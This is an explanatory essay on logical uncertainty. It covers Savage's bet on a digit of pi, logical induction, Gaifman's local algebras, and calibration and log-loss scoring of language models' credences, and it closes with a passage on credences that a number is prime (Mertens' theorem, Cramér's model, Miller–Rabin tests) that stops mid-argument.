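# Language models on primes, distant digits and program outputs: what probabilities they give to calculations they have not done

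## What it means to be uncertain about a calculation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic or calculation settles. 1,000,003 is either prime or not, the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is one definite digit, and a program with a known input and no random steps can print only one thing. Enough work would answer each question without any new observation. People usually have not done this work, so they hold a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in claims whose truth is already fixed.

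Statisticians and philosophers have worried about uncertainty over calculations since at least 1950, mainly as a gap in the theory of probability. It now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer questions about primes, digits and code and compute a probability for every piece of text they write. Those probabilities might follow base rates (the share of cases in a stated class for which a claim is true) and other patterns that a model could compute. They might instead follow surface cues, which are features of how a question is written that shift the model's answer but have no bearing on the correct one.

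### A bet on a remote digit of pi

In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory of probability, which Savage had done much to build, the person has to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Suppose a person wins $10 for correctly naming a digit. A blind guess is right about one time in ten, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit guarantees the $10, so the computation is worth at most $9 more. If the machine time costs $20, it is better to guess. The standard theory cannot represent this choice, because it assumes the person is already certain of the digit and has nothing to gain from computing it.

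Savage had seen the difficulty earlier. In the 1972 revision of his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, he lists things a person might be uncertain about, including whether an egg is rotten, yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago, the whole history of the universe and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He calls the last "a little anomalous" because a person could find out anything about pi by thinking hard enough. For example, a circle of radius 1 fits inside a square of side 2, so pi is less than 4, and refining this argument gives as many digits as anyone wants. He concludes in a footnote that a perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about a mathematical claim that a proof can decide. He therefore doubted that anyone could build a truly formal theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, though he noted that Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the subjective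 view of probability, was more hopeful.

The challenge is still open. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate it in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, where they ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing.

### Logical omniscience

Being uncertain about a calculation conflicts with the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a digit of pi. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose B is true. Since B is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, and must give it probability 1. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so B must get probability 0. In either case,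 the rule excludes intermediate probabilities such as 10%.

This result assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. The assumption does little harm in the early problems of probability theory, such as twenty tosses of a coin, where anyone can survey the possible outcomes and see how they are related, but it fails for the digits of pi.

Defenders of the rule argue from betting. Suppose the digit is a 7 and a person gives that claim a credence of 10%. This person will gladly sell, for 11 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The sale loses 89 cents in every logically possible world, because the digit is the same in all of them, and a credence that leads to a guaranteed loss looks irrational. The argument is weak because the seller cannot foresee the loss, and nobody can deliberately exploit the seller, without first computing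 the digit. By ordinary standards, this kind of uncertainty is reasonable. A student halfway through a truth table can reasonably grow more confident with each row that the formula is always true, while remaining uncertain about the rows still to come.

It is reasonable to demand certainty only from an agent with unlimited computation. We still need an account of bounded reasoners, which can use only a limited amount of computation on a question. Garrabrant and colleagues, who propose an algorithm called logical induction as a solution, use the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire to distinguish the bounded reasoner's problem from ordinary ignorance. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss. Only looking at the coin will reduce this uncertainty. Or the observer may know the input but not have worked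 out what the program does with it. For example, the program might output whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. In that case, the observer can and should update their credence just by thinking.

### Primes, digits and programs

Garrabrant and colleagues collect requirements from earlier writers for what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe about a calculation it has not done. The most relevant one here is that, lacking better information, the reasoner should give a claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. They admit that this is hard to state formally. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which claims count as similar, and that choice matters to different degrees for primes, distant digits and program outputs.

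Near one million, about one whole number in fourteen is prime, so 7% is a reasonable credence for a number about which a reasoner has noticed nothing else. The last digit gives more information. A large number that ends in 4 is not prime, and one that ends in 7 is more likely than average to be prime. Each quick check like this puts the number in a narrower class with its own base rate. A full check by the schoolbook method takes far more work, and for a ten-digit number it can mean dividing by all 9,592 primes below 100,000. Primes therefore test whether a reasoner starts from the right base rate and then adjusts by the right amount on partial evidence.

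Distant digits of pi offer no such clues. Nobody knows a quick way to tell that a far-off decimal digit is more likely to be a 7 than a 2, so the right credence is 10% for each digit. The digits are pseudorandom, which means that a rule fixes them but a reasoner with limited computation cannot distinguish them from chance. This is an assumption, since no one has proved even that each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion in the long run, but no computation so far gives a reason to doubt it. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that we should be suspicious of a reasoner who is almost sure, without a reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9. Digits are therefore a very clean test, because any consistent preference for one digit over another must come from something other than the mathematics. The one complication is that the early digits appear all over the internet, and a model that has memorized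 them is right to be confident about them.

Program outputs vary widely in how hard they are to predict. A reader can see at a glance what a program that adds 2 and 3 will print, but a loop of a thousand steps takes patience, and some programs would run for longer than anyone can wait. If a program prints a distant digit of pi, predicting its output is the same problem as predicting the digit. No single base rate covers all programs, and it is often unclear which ones count as similar, but some constraints still hold. A program that returns a single number for the input 7 cannot return both 0 and 1, so a reasoner can see without running it that the credences in those two outputs must not add up to more than 100%. If a program only ever prints numbers in a certain range, a good reasoner should learn to rule out the rest. Predicting program outputs tests whether a reasoner's confidence falls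 as the work gets harder, and whether their credences fit the facts that are easy to establish.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, such as words, pieces of words or groups of digits. Given some text, it computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, after "The 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is", it assigns some probability to each of the ten digits and a little to everything else. A separate step picks a token, often by a random draw from those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

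A language model produces each token with one pass through the same stack of layers. A pass takes somewhat more computation when the text is longer, but the number of layers is fixed, which limits the number of sequential steps. A model that answers directly, without writing out any working first, is therefore a bounded reasoner in a fairly literal sense. It has the same number of layers for deciding whether 9 is prime as for deciding whether a forty-digit number is.

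Written reasoning loosens the bound on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text for the next pass, so a model that sets out a long division line by line can use hundreds or thousands of passes, while a direct answer uses only a few. The same model can therefore fail at a calculation when it answers directly and be reliable when it writes out the steps. The right credence also differs between the two cases, and 7% would be unreasonable for someone who has just finished the division.

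A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer requests, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model. Pretraining penalises the model for giving low probability to the token that came next in the text. The later training typically rewards whole answers that people prefer or that pass some check, and a model can do well on it without its next-token probabilities matching how often those tokens are correct.

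A further problem for both kinds of model is that next-token probabilities belong to pieces of text, and a claim can be worded in many ways. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to say something about digit 5641 of pi. The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the digit, or because "Sure, it's an odd number" would have been an equally good reply.

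### Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: claims given 30% are true 30% of the time. Johnson and colleagues define it in a way that suits bounded reasoners particularly well. Sort all the possible inputs into groups, so that the model treats every input in a group alike. The model is calibrated if there is some such sorting for which its probability always equals the average truth within the group. In symbols, with Φ(x) for the group that input x falls into,

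p̂(y | x) = E[ p(y | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x) ],

where p̂ is the model's probability for the answer y, p is the true probability, and E is the average over inputs X drawn from the same source as the questions. They note that the everyday definition is equivalent: if the equation holds for any sorting, it also holds when the groups are simply the inputs that receive the same probabilities.

A calculation has a fixed answer, so the true probability of any claim about it is 0 or 1, and average probabilities can be found by counting. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime. A model that cannot distinguish between them is calibrated if it gives each one a 25% probability of being prime. A model that can only tell odd from even should give 48% for the odd numbers, since 24 of the 50 are prime, and 2% for the even numbers, since only 2 is prime. Both models are calibrated, but the second model's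 probabilities are more informative. The right probabilities also depend on how the numbers are chosen. If a tester picks primes half the time, the first model should give 50%.

Johnson and colleagues make the same point with coins. A predictor might give heads a 50% probability because it knows that the coin is fair, or because half the coins it could be facing are biased towards heads, half are equally biased towards tails, and it cannot tell which kind it has. It is calibrated in both cases. In the first case there is nothing more to know about the coin, while in the second a better-informed predictor could do much better. The probability alone does not show which case holds. Their paper is mainly about a training method that does show this, which they tested on several tasks, including statements about the digits of pi.

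With calculations this ambiguity disappears, at least for yes-or-no questions. Whether a number is prime is not a matter of chance, so a credence of 50% that it is prime can only reflect what the reasoner has failed to work out. For the same reason, calibration alone is a weak test, because a model can pass it by giving every number the base rate of primes.

### The logarithmic score

A score that rewards knowledge as well as calibration must depend on the probability given to the correct answer. One such score is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log₂ p bits to a reasoner who assigned probability p to the correct answer. The penalty is zero if the reasoner was certain of the correct answer and 1 bit if they gave it 50%, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

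A reasoner who gives 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi has a log loss of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits, whatever the digit is. Another reasoner, with a hunch that the digit is 7, might give 91% to 7 and 1% to each of the other digits. The loss is then 0.14 bits if the digit is 7, but nine times out of ten it is not, and the loss is 6.64 bits. The average is 5.99 bits, so following the hunch is much worse than admitting ignorance. Only a reasoner who computes the digit can expect a loss below 3.32 bits, and computing it brings the loss to zero. For a roll of a fair ten-sided die, no amount of thinking could bring the expected loss below 3.32 bits.

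The score also separates the two calibrated models of the numbers up to 100. The average penalty is 0.81 bits per number for the model that always assigns 25%, and 0.57 bits for the one that distinguishes odd numbers from even ones.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so a reasoner gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credences. Up to the choice of units, it is also the penalty that pretraining applies to every token, called cross-entropy. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way should become better calibrated as it improves. That is a reason to expect sensible probabilities from pretrained models, but only on the kind of text they trained on. People mention primes because they are prime, so a model could match the frequencies in such text very well and still be far off on a number chosen at random.

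## Theories of rational credence for unproved statements

The logarithmic score measures the accuracy of a credence once someone has worked out the answer, but a reasoner also needs a way to choose the credence beforehand. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have proposed several since the 1960s. Most of these proposals drop the requirement of logical omniscience, and they differ in what they require instead.

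### Beliefs not yet put together

The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a 1967 reply to Savage (reprinted as Hacking, 2012). He argued that the problem comes from an unrealistic picture of knowledge. People can know A, know that A implies B, and know how to draw the conclusion, but still not know B because they have never put the two beliefs together.

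Hacking therefore applies the probability axioms only to logical relations the person knows. Suppose a woman is certain that 7 × 13 = 91 but has a credence of 60% that 91 is prime. She is incoherent from the start on the standard theory, but on Hacking's weaker theory she is at fault only after she connects the two beliefs, and then her credence that 91 is prime must drop to zero. Likewise, a guaranteed loss counts against her only if she could recognise it from what she already knows.

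This is realistic but very permissive. Until she makes the connection, 1% and 99% are just as acceptable as 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to every proposal that relaxes the axioms until a proof turns up, because such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before then. The constraints also depend on what a person has noticed, so someone who never compares her beliefs can hardly violate them.

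### Proofs within a finite set of sentences

The logician Haim Gaifman wanted the probability axioms to hold in full, but only over a limited set of statements. His paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) proposes a way to define that set.

Gaifman rejects the obvious approach, which is to limit the length of proofs so that a reasoner is answerable only for what is provable in, say, 100 lines, because short proofs can be combined into long ones. Suppose 80 lines show that A and B are equivalent, and another 80 show that B and C are. The axioms then require equal credence in A and B, and in B and C. A and C must therefore have equal credence too, although the proof connecting them takes 160 lines. Every line of a long proof follows from earlier lines in a single step, so repeating the argument restores the requirement to be certain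 of every theorem.

Gaifman instead limits the reasoner to a finite set of sentences, and a proof counts only if every line belongs to the set. If such a proof shows that two sentences are equivalent, they receive the same credence. Combining sentences with "and", "or" and "not" then gives a finite structure, which Gaifman calls a local algebra, and all the usual axioms hold inside it. Joining short proofs causes no trouble, because two proofs that stay inside the set make a longer proof that also stays inside. A theorem can still have a credence below 1 if every proof of it needs a sentence outside the set.

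For the 87,653rd digit of pi, the set of sentences might include the ten possible values and the statement that exactly one of them is correct, but none of the intermediate results of computing pi. A credence of 10% in each value then satisfies every axiom. Further reasoning adds sentences to the set, and once it contains the whole computation, the credence must be 1 for the correct value and 0 for the others.

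A credence of 91% in a 7 and 1% in each other digit satisfies the axioms of a local algebra equally well, because the axioms only constrain how credences relate to one another. Gaifman works out sensible values for primes, but the axioms do not require those values.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) introduced a minimum test for the size of a credence. The test relies on Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9.

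Powers of 3 provably obey Benford's law. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds about 0.477 to the logarithm, and in the long run these steps spread the fractional parts evenly between 0 and 1.

The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows far too fast to compute. The first term is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the third term's first digit. A reasoner that works within a set time limit passes the test if its credence that the nth term begins with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This criterion assumes, without proof, that the sequence obeys Benford's law, as powers of 3 do in general, and that no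 quick rule predicts its first digits any better.

A program can pass by simply storing the number 0.30103, so the paper also sets a general version of the test. It covers any sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin that lands on "true" with probability p. To make "look like" precise, take any program, k bits long, that quickly picks out some of the sentences, and let r be the share of true ones among the first m it picks. The sequence qualifies if there is a constant c such that, for every such program and every m from 3 upwards,

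|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks about as fast as the average of a real coin's flips converges, and a real coin would satisfy the condition with probability 1. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will pick out an unusual run of flips by chance.

The paper gives an algorithm that passes the test. To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm uses classes of sentences that contain this one and that short programs can recognise. A candidate probability does well if, for each such class, there is another simple class such that the settled sentences belonging to both are true at about the candidate rate. The algorithm outputs the candidate that does best in its worst case. This is one formal way to define which claims count as similar, but the search runs through too many pairs of programs to be practical.

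As more and more double negations are added to a sentence, the algorithm's credence in it goes to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. The paper leaves open whether any method can pass the general test and also settle on a definite credence for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable, and whether the final credences could together satisfy the probability axioms.

### Logical induction

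In *Logical Induction*, published the following year, Garrabrant and colleagues achieve both aims for a closely related notion of apparent randomness. They treat credences as prices. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a credence of 30% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The reasoner sets new prices each day while a slow process of proof releases theorems. By day n, for example, this process might have released every theorem of standard arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

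Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders. Their orders must change continuously as prices change, which avoids a paradox. For example, a sentence might be equivalent to "this sentence's price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its share is worth $1; otherwise the share is worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. A trader that switches gradually has some price at which it does not trade.

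On day n, a trader must also compute its strategy within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems released so far. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only a limited amount before the theorem is released, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day forever.

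The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices. It keeps the betting argument for the probability axioms but limits the opposing bettor's computing power. Selling a ticket on a true claim about a distant digit for 11 cents is safe as long as no trader can regularly find such digits in time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their program merges a growing list of traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the merged trader has almost nothing to gain. They call any sequence of prices that meets the criterion a logical inductor, and prove that the prices converge to values that satisfy all the probability axioms.

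The more useful results describe the prices before they converge. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that an efficient program can find, a trader could profit from it, so the prices must come to reflect it.

### Pseudorandom sequences and the digits of pi

A separate theorem covers sequences in which there is no such pattern to find. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, each of them provable or refutable, and let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. A trader might try to pick out favourable cases by giving each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which it computes efficiently and which may depend on the prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such set of weights with an infinite total,

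(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

The theorem states that if no efficient rule can find a part of the sequence whose statements are true more or less often than the rest, a logical inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches the base rate p as n grows.

The paper's abstract illustrates this with the claim that the nth digit of pi is a 7, assuming that late digits are hard to predict. In the formal example, the nth sentence is instead about digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, a standard example of extremely fast growth. Under the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out.

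The choice matters because a trader could beat a market that always priced each possible value of pi's nth digit at 10 cents. On day n, the trader would compute the digit, buy the share in the correct value and later collect a dollar. Classical series for pi give the first n digits in roughly n² steps of schoolbook arithmetic, which is polynomial in n. A logical inductor's credences about the nth digit on day n must therefore approach 0 and 1. They approach 10% only for digits that traders cannot compute in time, such as the Ackermann digits if no shortcut to them exists. Checking whether n is prime by trial division takes fewer than n divisions, so a logical inductor's credence on day n that n is prime must also approach 0 or 1.

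The 10% and 7% from everyday examples are thus right only relative to a limit on computation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework also works with a tighter limit than polynomial time, such as a multiple of n² steps, which would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

Correlated questions cause a different difficulty, because they can make a reasoner with the right credences look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are equivalent to one claim that a certain Ackermann digit is even. If nobody can predict the digits, 50% is the right credence in every sentence. But once a cluster of a billion sentences turns out true, nearly all the sentences the reasoner has given 50% are true, even though the billion sentences amount to a single question. Calibration results for logical inductors therefore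 need conditions, such as that the frequency of truth converges or that the reasoner learns earlier answers before giving its next credence.

### Program outputs and halting

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and the program takes longer to run as its input grows. Running it on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take an enormous amount of time. Even without the result of that run, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2 approaches 1 as n grows, however slow the program is. The inductor's credence in the general rule stays below 1 even in the limit, because the rule is unprovable.

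Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the situation of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a series of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

The credences in 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to 1, even when the reasoner has little idea which output is correct. A logical inductor learns relations between programs in the same way. If one program reports an error only on inputs for which a second program outputs 0, the credence that the second outputs 0 will come to be at least as high as the credence that the first reports an error. The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values that a program can list in polynomial time.

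Whether a program eventually stops, or halts, is harder to predict because no algorithm can decide it in every case, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. A logical inductor can still do well on many families of programs. If an efficient method generates a sequence of programs that all halt, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1 as n grows. This credence approaches 0 if the programs provably never halt.

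Some programs run forever but cannot be proved to, so the reasoner can never become certain that they do. But in a sequence of such programs, its credence that the nth program will halt within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows, for any computable function f. The reasoner can therefore stop expecting an answer from a program without settling whether it ever halts.

### How much the theorems guarantee

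All these results describe what happens eventually. A credence that approaches 10% may be far from it for the first trillion days, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. They also prove that a logical inductor would still meet the criterion if someone ruined its credences on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every credence on day 23 to zero. Strictly speaking, then, no finite record of credences can show that a reasoner violates the criterion.

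They also describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses computation inefficiently and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about, so it does not help Savage's bettor decide whether a digit is worth computing.

### Degrees of incoherence

Some philosophers would keep logical omniscience as the ideal. Declan Smithies, in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), argues that rationality requires it and that we tolerate people who fall short because of human limits. On this view, giving 10% to each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi is excusable but not ideal. The view is attractive because reasoning alone is enough to find the digit. But everyone who has not done the computation falls short of the ideal, and the ideal by itself gives no reason to prefer an even 10% to a groundless 91% on one value.

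Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who restated Savage's challenge in 2019, keep the ideal and measure how far a person is from it. Suppose someone gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are sure to lose 20 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, or 10 cents on the dollar. The rate of incoherence is the largest guaranteed loss an opponent can arrange, relative to the size of the bets, which can be measured by face value or in other ways.

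The measure works well for inconsistencies that an observer can find without knowing the answer. If someone gives 15% to each of the ten possible values of a digit, an opponent can sell them ten $1 tickets, one on each value, for $1.50 and pay back $1. The loss is 50 cents, or 5 cents per dollar of face value. The measure works less well once the true digit counts as a logical truth. Someone who gives 10% to each value will then sell the winning ticket for 10 cents, a loss rate of 90%. Someone who gives 91% to a hunch and 1% to each of the other digits has a loss rate of 9% if the hunch is right and 99% if it is wrong. If the hunch is right one time in ten, the average is again 90%. On this measure, a groundless hunch is on average no worse than admitted ignorance, but it does much worse on the logarithmic score.

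### From ideal reasoners to language models

None of these theorems applies directly to a language model, because a model's computation and training are finite, while the theorems are about a reasoner that gets more computing time every day without end. But we can still test a model's credences by betting against them using rules that take little computation. If a model gave every number near a million a 7% chance of being prime, a trader could sell bets at that price on the numbers ending in 4 and never pay out. A good bounded reasoner would not lose money this way to a trader using any rule that the reasoner has enough computation to apply itself.

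When a model cannot find a better pattern with the computation it has available, its credences should match the base rate. They should also add up to 1 across a program's possible outputs, and written reasoning should move them towards the correct answer.

The theories don't specify how many examples a model should need before it picks up a pattern, or which patterns a given stack of layers can compute. "Polynomial time" has no meaning for a single number and a single model. Logical induction also assumes a proof process that eventually settles every decidable sentence, but pretraining text isn't guaranteed to do this.

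## What probability a bounded reasoner should give that a number is prime

Number theory supplies a base rate for primes at almost every level of effort. If a computer draws a 100-digit number N at random, someone who has only counted its digits should give a probability of about 0.43% that N is prime. Dividing N by a few small primes can raise this to 2% or 4%, and a few hundred multiplications can raise it almost to certainty.

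### The density of primes

The prime number theorem states that there are about N/ln N primes up to N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Long before it was proved, Carl Friedrich Gauss used counts of the primes up to 3 million to find that about 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime (*Primes in short intervals*, 2020). For a 100-digit number, ln N is about 230, so about one in 230 such numbers, or 0.43%, is prime. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls 1/ln N a reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime for someone who has not tried any divisibility tests.

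The natural logarithm of a number grows in proportion to its number of digits, so a 200-digit number is half as likely to be prime as a 100-digit one. A person who gives a 100-digit number a 50% chance of being prime because they have no idea whether it is has a log loss of 1 bit, while one who says 0.43% has an average loss of 0.04 bits. Someone who calls every 100-digit number composite is right 99.6% of the time without knowing anything about any particular number, so high accuracy on random numbers is weak evidence that someone can tell primes from composites.

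### Dividing by small primes

Half of all numbers are even, and only one even number is prime, so learning that N is odd doubles the credence. Learning that N is not a multiple of 3 multiplies it by 3/2, because the same primes are now spread over two thirds as many numbers. In general, ruling out a prime factor p multiplies the credence by p/(p − 1). If N has no factor among 2, 3, 5 and 7, the multiplier is

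2 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 = 4.375,

and the credence rises to 1.9%. If N has no factor among the 25 primes below 100, the multiplier is about 8.3 and the credence is 3.6%.

These multipliers are easy to get wrong. Yarmish, Yarmish and Yarmish (2017), in *Finding Large Primes*, discard multiples of 3 from a pool of random 75-digit numbers and multiply the chance of a prime by 3, but the correct factor is 3/2. This gives them 4.3% instead of 2.2% for numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and are not multiples of 3. They tested 100 such numbers and found 5 primes, which is close enough to 4.3% that the mistake did not show. A rate of 2.2% would produce 5 or more primes about 7% of the time.

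If N has a small factor, the credence falls to zero. About 23% of numbers are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and for those the credence rises to 1.9%. The average credence after the divisions is therefore 23% of 1.9%, or 0.43%, which equals the credence before them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a similar general requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

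The requirement applies on average, so in a single case correct calculation can make a credence less accurate. If N is the product of two 50-digit primes, no one has time to find a factor by trial division, and each failed division raises the credence that N is prime. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, expect this to happen even to an ideal reasoner, because a valid argument can move a credence away from the truth.

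### Mertens' theorem

Franz Mertens proved a general rule for these products in 1874. If z is large, the share of numbers with no prime factor up to z is

∏ (1 − 1/p) ≈ e^(−γ)/ln z ≈ 0.56/ln z,

where the product runs over the primes p up to z, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Dividing 1/ln N by this share gives the credence for a number that has survived:

P(N is prime | no factor up to z) ≈ 1.78 × ln z / ln N.

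For z = 100 this gives 3.6%, which matches the direct calculation. For z = 1,000,000 it gives 10.7%, but the reasoner must divide by up to 78,498 primes. Doubling the credence requires squaring z, so trial division soon becomes a poor use of time.

### Where independence fails

Multiplying the factors together treats divisibility by one prime as independent of divisibility by another. This is almost exactly right for small primes. Any 210 consecutive numbers contain every combination of remainders after division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 exactly once, and exactly 48 of them are divisible by none of these primes. For all the primes below 100, the combinations repeat every 2 × 10^36 numbers or so, and the 100-digit numbers contain an enormous number of these complete cycles.

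The assumption fails when z gets close to the square root of N. A number with no prime factor up to its square root is certainly prime, so the credence should reach 100% there, but Mertens' rule gives 1.78 × ½, or 89%. Equivalently, the product over all primes up to the square root of N is about 1.12/ln N, 12% above the true density. Near one million, the product over the primes below 1,000 is 8.1%, but only 7.2% of numbers are prime.

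The cycle for all primes up to 10^50 is far longer than the list of 100-digit numbers, so those numbers need not contain each combination of residues equally often. Some combinations cannot occur. For example, a 100-digit number cannot have three different prime factors above 10^34, because their product would have more than 100 digits, but assuming independence gives this a positive probability.

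Christiano, Neyman and Xu treat independence as a default, which they call the presumption of independence. If a reasoner has estimates for two claims and knows nothing about how they are related, it should multiply the estimates, and revise the answer if it later notices a connection. They derive the density of primes from this presumption by taking the chance that x is prime to be the product of (1 − 1/p) over every prime p below x. Since that chance depends on how many smaller primes there are, this gives a recurrence whose solution is close to 1/ln x.

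This is the right answer, but the actual primes do not satisfy the recurrence. By Mertens' theorem, the product over actual primes up to x is about 0.56/ln x. The product over primes up to the square root of x is twice that, which is too large. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, stop near x^0.56, a point they choose to make the product match the known density. Independence therefore explains why the density is proportional to 1/ln x, but it does not reliably give the constant.

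### Cramér's random primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed studying the primes with a random model in which each number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The model predicts that the largest gap between primes up to x is about (ln x)². Banks and colleagues report that the gap closest to this prediction in tables up to 10^18 is 1,132, after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is 92% of the predicted size.

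Cramér's model does much worse on claims about several nearby numbers. It gives a chance of about 0.002% that a 100-digit N and N + 1 are both prime, but one of them is even, so the right credence is zero. The mathematician Andrew Granville repaired the model in the 1990s by discarding the numbers with small prime factors and raising the probability of the rest. *Prime Running Functions* (2020) uses a version in which a number that shares no factor with a chosen number Q is "prime" with probability c/ln n, where c is the factor by which the discarding raises the probability. The credence after trial division is calculated in the same way. Helmut Maier showed that some short intervals also contain more or fewer primes than Cramér's model allows, although the deviations he constructed are extremely small, as *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) points out.

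Divisibility by small primes also affects the credence that N and N + 2 are both prime. Treating the two as independent gives 1/(ln N)². But N + 2 is odd whenever N is, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2 rather than 1/4, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3 rather than 4/9, which lowers it by a quarter. Correcting for the larger primes in the same way gives a final multiplier of about 1.32. A reasoner can therefore have the right credence for every single number and still be wrong about pairs if it treats them as independent.

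Christiano and colleagues use a similar example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The presumption of independence implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 in which both numbers are prime. Anyone who notices that one of the two numbers must be even will reject this conclusion. The probability of 1 accounted for chance variation in the number of pairs, but not for the possibility of overlooking a connection between the numbers. A person who relies on such arguments should allow for that possibility, but the arguments do not determine how much probability to give it.

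Nobody has yet turned this style of reasoning into a formal method. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including linearity and respect for proofs, and know of no estimator that has them all. They think formal theories such as logical induction do not provide the missing method, because a logical inductor could learn to rely on arguments from independence after such arguments had predicted well, but would not identify a good one the first time.

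### Randomised tests

There are much faster ways to show that a number is composite than looking for a factor by trial division. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime, then b^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N for every whole number b from 1 to N − 1. A tester can pick one of these b at random and compute the remainder. Any result other than 1 proves that N is composite, without revealing a factor. With repeated squaring, computing the remainder takes a few hundred multiplications for a 100-digit number.

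Some composite numbers pass Fermat's test. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but 2^340 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass for every b with which they share no factor. The smallest is 561.

The Miller–Rabin test is stricter because it also checks the intermediate squarings. If N is prime, a number whose square leaves remainder 1 must itself leave remainder 1 or N − 1. When divided by 341, 2^85 leaves remainder 32, and 32^2 = 1,024 leaves remainder 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, 341 cannot be prime. Michael Rabin and Louis Monier proved that an odd composite number passes this test for at most a quarter of the possible choices of b.

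Haim Gaifman, whose local algebras leave room for uncertainty about unproved theorems, worked out what credence a reasoner should have after a number passes k such tests with independently chosen values of b. A prime always passes. A composite number passes all k with probability at most 4^(−k). By Bayes' theorem,

odds that N is prime after k passes ≥ 4^k × odds beforehand.

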